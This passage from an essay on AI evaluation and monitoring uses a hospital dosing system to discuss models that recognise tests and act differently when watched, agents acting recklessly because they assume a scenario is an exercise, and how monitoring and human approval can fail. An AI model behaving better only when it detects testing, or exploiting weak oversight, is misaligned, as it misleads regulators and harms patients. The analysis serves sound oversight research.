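(0.206 × 1) + (0.794 × 5) ≈ 4.2 per cent,

which is fairly close to the 5 per cent that users would see. If it recognises 90 per cent of tests, they will measure 1.4 per cent. A model that behaves the same way whatever it believes would give an accurate result even if it recognised every test. So developers who report only how often a model mentions being tested leave out half of what a regulator needs. A model can also recognise a test without writing anything about it, which means that counts of such remarks probably understate recognition.

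An agent's belief that it is being tested can also make its behaviour worse. It might attack a real computer because it assumes that the computer is part of an exercise and nothing is at stake. Testers who teach agents that strange situations are usually tests may therefore make them less careful when a strange situation is real.

### Monitoring and a running count

The usual reply to these problems is to keep checking the system while people use it. Real cases come from current conditions and the current version, and if a pharmacist picks doses for review afterwards, the system has no test to detect. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o supports this reply, since two days of real use revealed what the company's tests had missed.

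The pharmacist needs a rule for deciding whether a few harmful doses are bad luck or a sign that something has changed. Suppose the system normally gives a harmful dose in 0.1 per cent of cases, and she wants to know quickly if the rate rises to 0.5 per cent. After each dose, she can update a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far at the higher rate divided by their probability at the normal rate. The ratio starts at 1. A harmful dose multiplies it by 0.005/0.001, or 5, and an acceptable dose multiplies it by 0.995/0.999, or about 0.996. She raises the alarm when the ratio reaches 1,000.

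If the rate really is 0.5 per cent, the logarithm of the ratio grows on average by

0.005 × ln 5 + 0.995 × ln(0.995/0.999) ≈ 0.00406

with each dose. The logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.91, and 6.91/0.00406 is about 1,700. So she will need about 1,700 doses on average, or eight or nine days at 200 doses a day. If the rate never rises, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000, however long she watches.

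This version of the test is slow to detect a change after a long period of good results. Every acceptable dose lowers the ratio, so after a year without a change it will be extremely small. If the rate then rises, the ratio will take about 45,000 doses, or more than seven months, to reach 1,000. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed resetting the ratio to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The average delay is then never much more than about 1,700 doses. The pharmacist will eventually get a false alarm, but on average only once in more than 400,000 doses, or over five years.

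The calculation assumes that she recognises every harmful dose. If she misses half of them, she sees a rate of 0.25 per cent when the true rate has risen to 0.5 per cent. The harmful doses she notices then raise the ratio only about as fast as all the other doses lower it. The alarm takes more than 7,000 doses on average, by which time over 35 patients have received a harmful one. She can shorten the delay by setting the test for the rates she expects to see, but to do that she has to know what share of harmful doses she misses.

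She may also miss every error of a new kind. Suppose patients on the antibiotic bleed three weeks after leaving hospital, and their family doctors attribute the bleeding to age. The rate she sees would stay at 0.1 per cent, so no threshold for that rate would reveal the errors. The hospital could find them only by calling a random sample of patients a month after they leave, or by comparing its total number of bleeds with that of hospitals that don't use the system.

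A running count also works only when the first few failures are tolerable. Eight or nine harmful doses are a lot to allow before an alarm, and even one successful attack on an electricity grid would be far too many. Operators can partly avoid Wiener's problem of understanding a machine too late by requiring approval for some of an agent's actions, such as deleting records or contacting outside computers. This slows the agent down, and the person who approves the actions may stop reading them carefully once the first few hundred have been harmless.

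### Trust in a system that has to be watched

*How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (Ferrario and Loi, 2022) treats trust as relying on a system with little or no monitoring. The doctor who stopped checking doses after a year trusted the system in this sense. On this account, trust comes in degrees, and more monitoring means less trust. Whether the trust is a good idea depends on the reasons for it, so the paper distinguishes four kinds of doctor.

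| | Checks the system little | Checks the system closely |
|---|---|---|
| Has good grounds to think it reliable | A trained doctor who has used it often and knows its typical errors | A careful doctor who finds it useful but watches for mistakes |
| Has no such grounds | An enthusiast who likes the interface or has heard colleagues praise it | A newcomer who has never used it |

Only the trained doctor has what they regard as the best kind of trust. She justifiably believes that the system is reliable, she came to believe this because it is in fact reliable, and she checks less because of that belief. A doctor who would like to check but has no time doesn't trust the system in this sense, even if she checks no more doses than the trained doctor.

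The persistence assumption makes the trained doctor's position hard to maintain. Her grounds for trusting the system come from past use of a particular version with particular patients, and both can change without any sign at the bedside. Baron argued that a long record can make it reasonable to stop questioning a system. That is plausible for a device that stays the same, but if a provider can change the system overnight, some reasons to question it remain however long the record gets.

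One response is to trust the system partly and work out how much harm and checking each level of trust would involve. If the pharmacist checks 5 per cent of the 200 daily doses, or ten a day, her test takes about 170 days to reach 1,700 doses. By then, the hospital will have given about 170 harmful doses at the higher error rate, compared with 34 at the normal rate. If she checks every dose, the alarm sounds after eight or nine harmful doses, but the hospital saves none of her time. How much she can reasonably trust the system therefore depends on how bad the errors are and how much her time is worth, as well as on its record.

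In another response, Ferrario and Loi argue that patients can trust a doctor and an AI system together if the doctor catches enough of the system's mistakes. Patients rarely deal with the system directly, so their trust depends on the doctor who uses it. Ferrario and Loi describe a dermatologist who disagrees with a system about a skin lesion. An explanation tool shows that the system relied on parts of the photograph far from the lesion, so he follows his own judgment. The explanation makes his checking more effective, but it gives him no reason to check the system less. On this view, the public can trust AI in medicine only if it can trust doctors to keep checking the AI's output.

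I think this description is roughly right for a system that must always be watched, but it shifts much of the burden to the person watching.

If the system is wrong once in 1,000 doses, the doctor has to examine about 1,000 recommendations to find one error, and few people stay alert for that long. A patient who trusts the doctor and the system together is assuming that the doctor still checks each recommendation. The hospital can test this by occasionally inserting a wrong dose for the doctor to review, and stopping it from reaching the patient if the doctor approves it.

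On this account, the hospital can rely on a system that needs permanent monitoring, but can't fully trust it. Hospitals already treat many useful things this way. Laboratories, for example, rely on instruments that they have to recalibrate on a schedule. The main practical decision is how often to recheck the system.

### How long an assessment stays good

Hospitals could collect evidence on whether a dosing system still behaves correctly by keeping an unchanged copy of the approved version alongside the one in use. Every month, both would recommend doses for the same random sample of current patients and for stored records of patients from the original trial. Pharmacists would judge the doses without knowing which version recommended them. Hospitals would also submit some records twice, once with signs of a test, such as a study number, and once without.

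| What the pharmacists find | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The frozen copy does as well as before, but the system in use does worse | The system has changed |
| Both do worse on current patients but as well as before on the stored ones | The patients or their treatment have changed |
| The system in use does better on records marked as tests | It responds to signs of testing |

Researchers could use results from many hospitals to measure how long systems typically run before they fall below the standard they were approved on, and to find out what happened just before. Suppose 60 hospitals used their systems for a year with no updates and no major changes in treatment, and none of the systems fell below the standard. By the rule of three, fewer than about 5 per cent of such systems would probably fall below it in a year. A regulator could then let an approval stand until something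 specific happened, such as an update or a new drug. If ten of the 60 had fallen below the standard with no visible cause, approvals would need an expiry date.

Until someone has such figures, it seems unwise to approve a system for ten years based on a six-month trial. Littlewood and Strigini found that a system that has run for a given time without failure has only an even chance of running that long again without one.

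The study would depend on developers keeping old versions available. In 2023, AI as Normal Technology criticised OpenAI for maintaining dated versions of its models for only a few months. A hospital can't compare this month's system with the approved version if that version no longer exists, so a regulator who wanted these measurements would have to require developers to keep it as a condition of approval.
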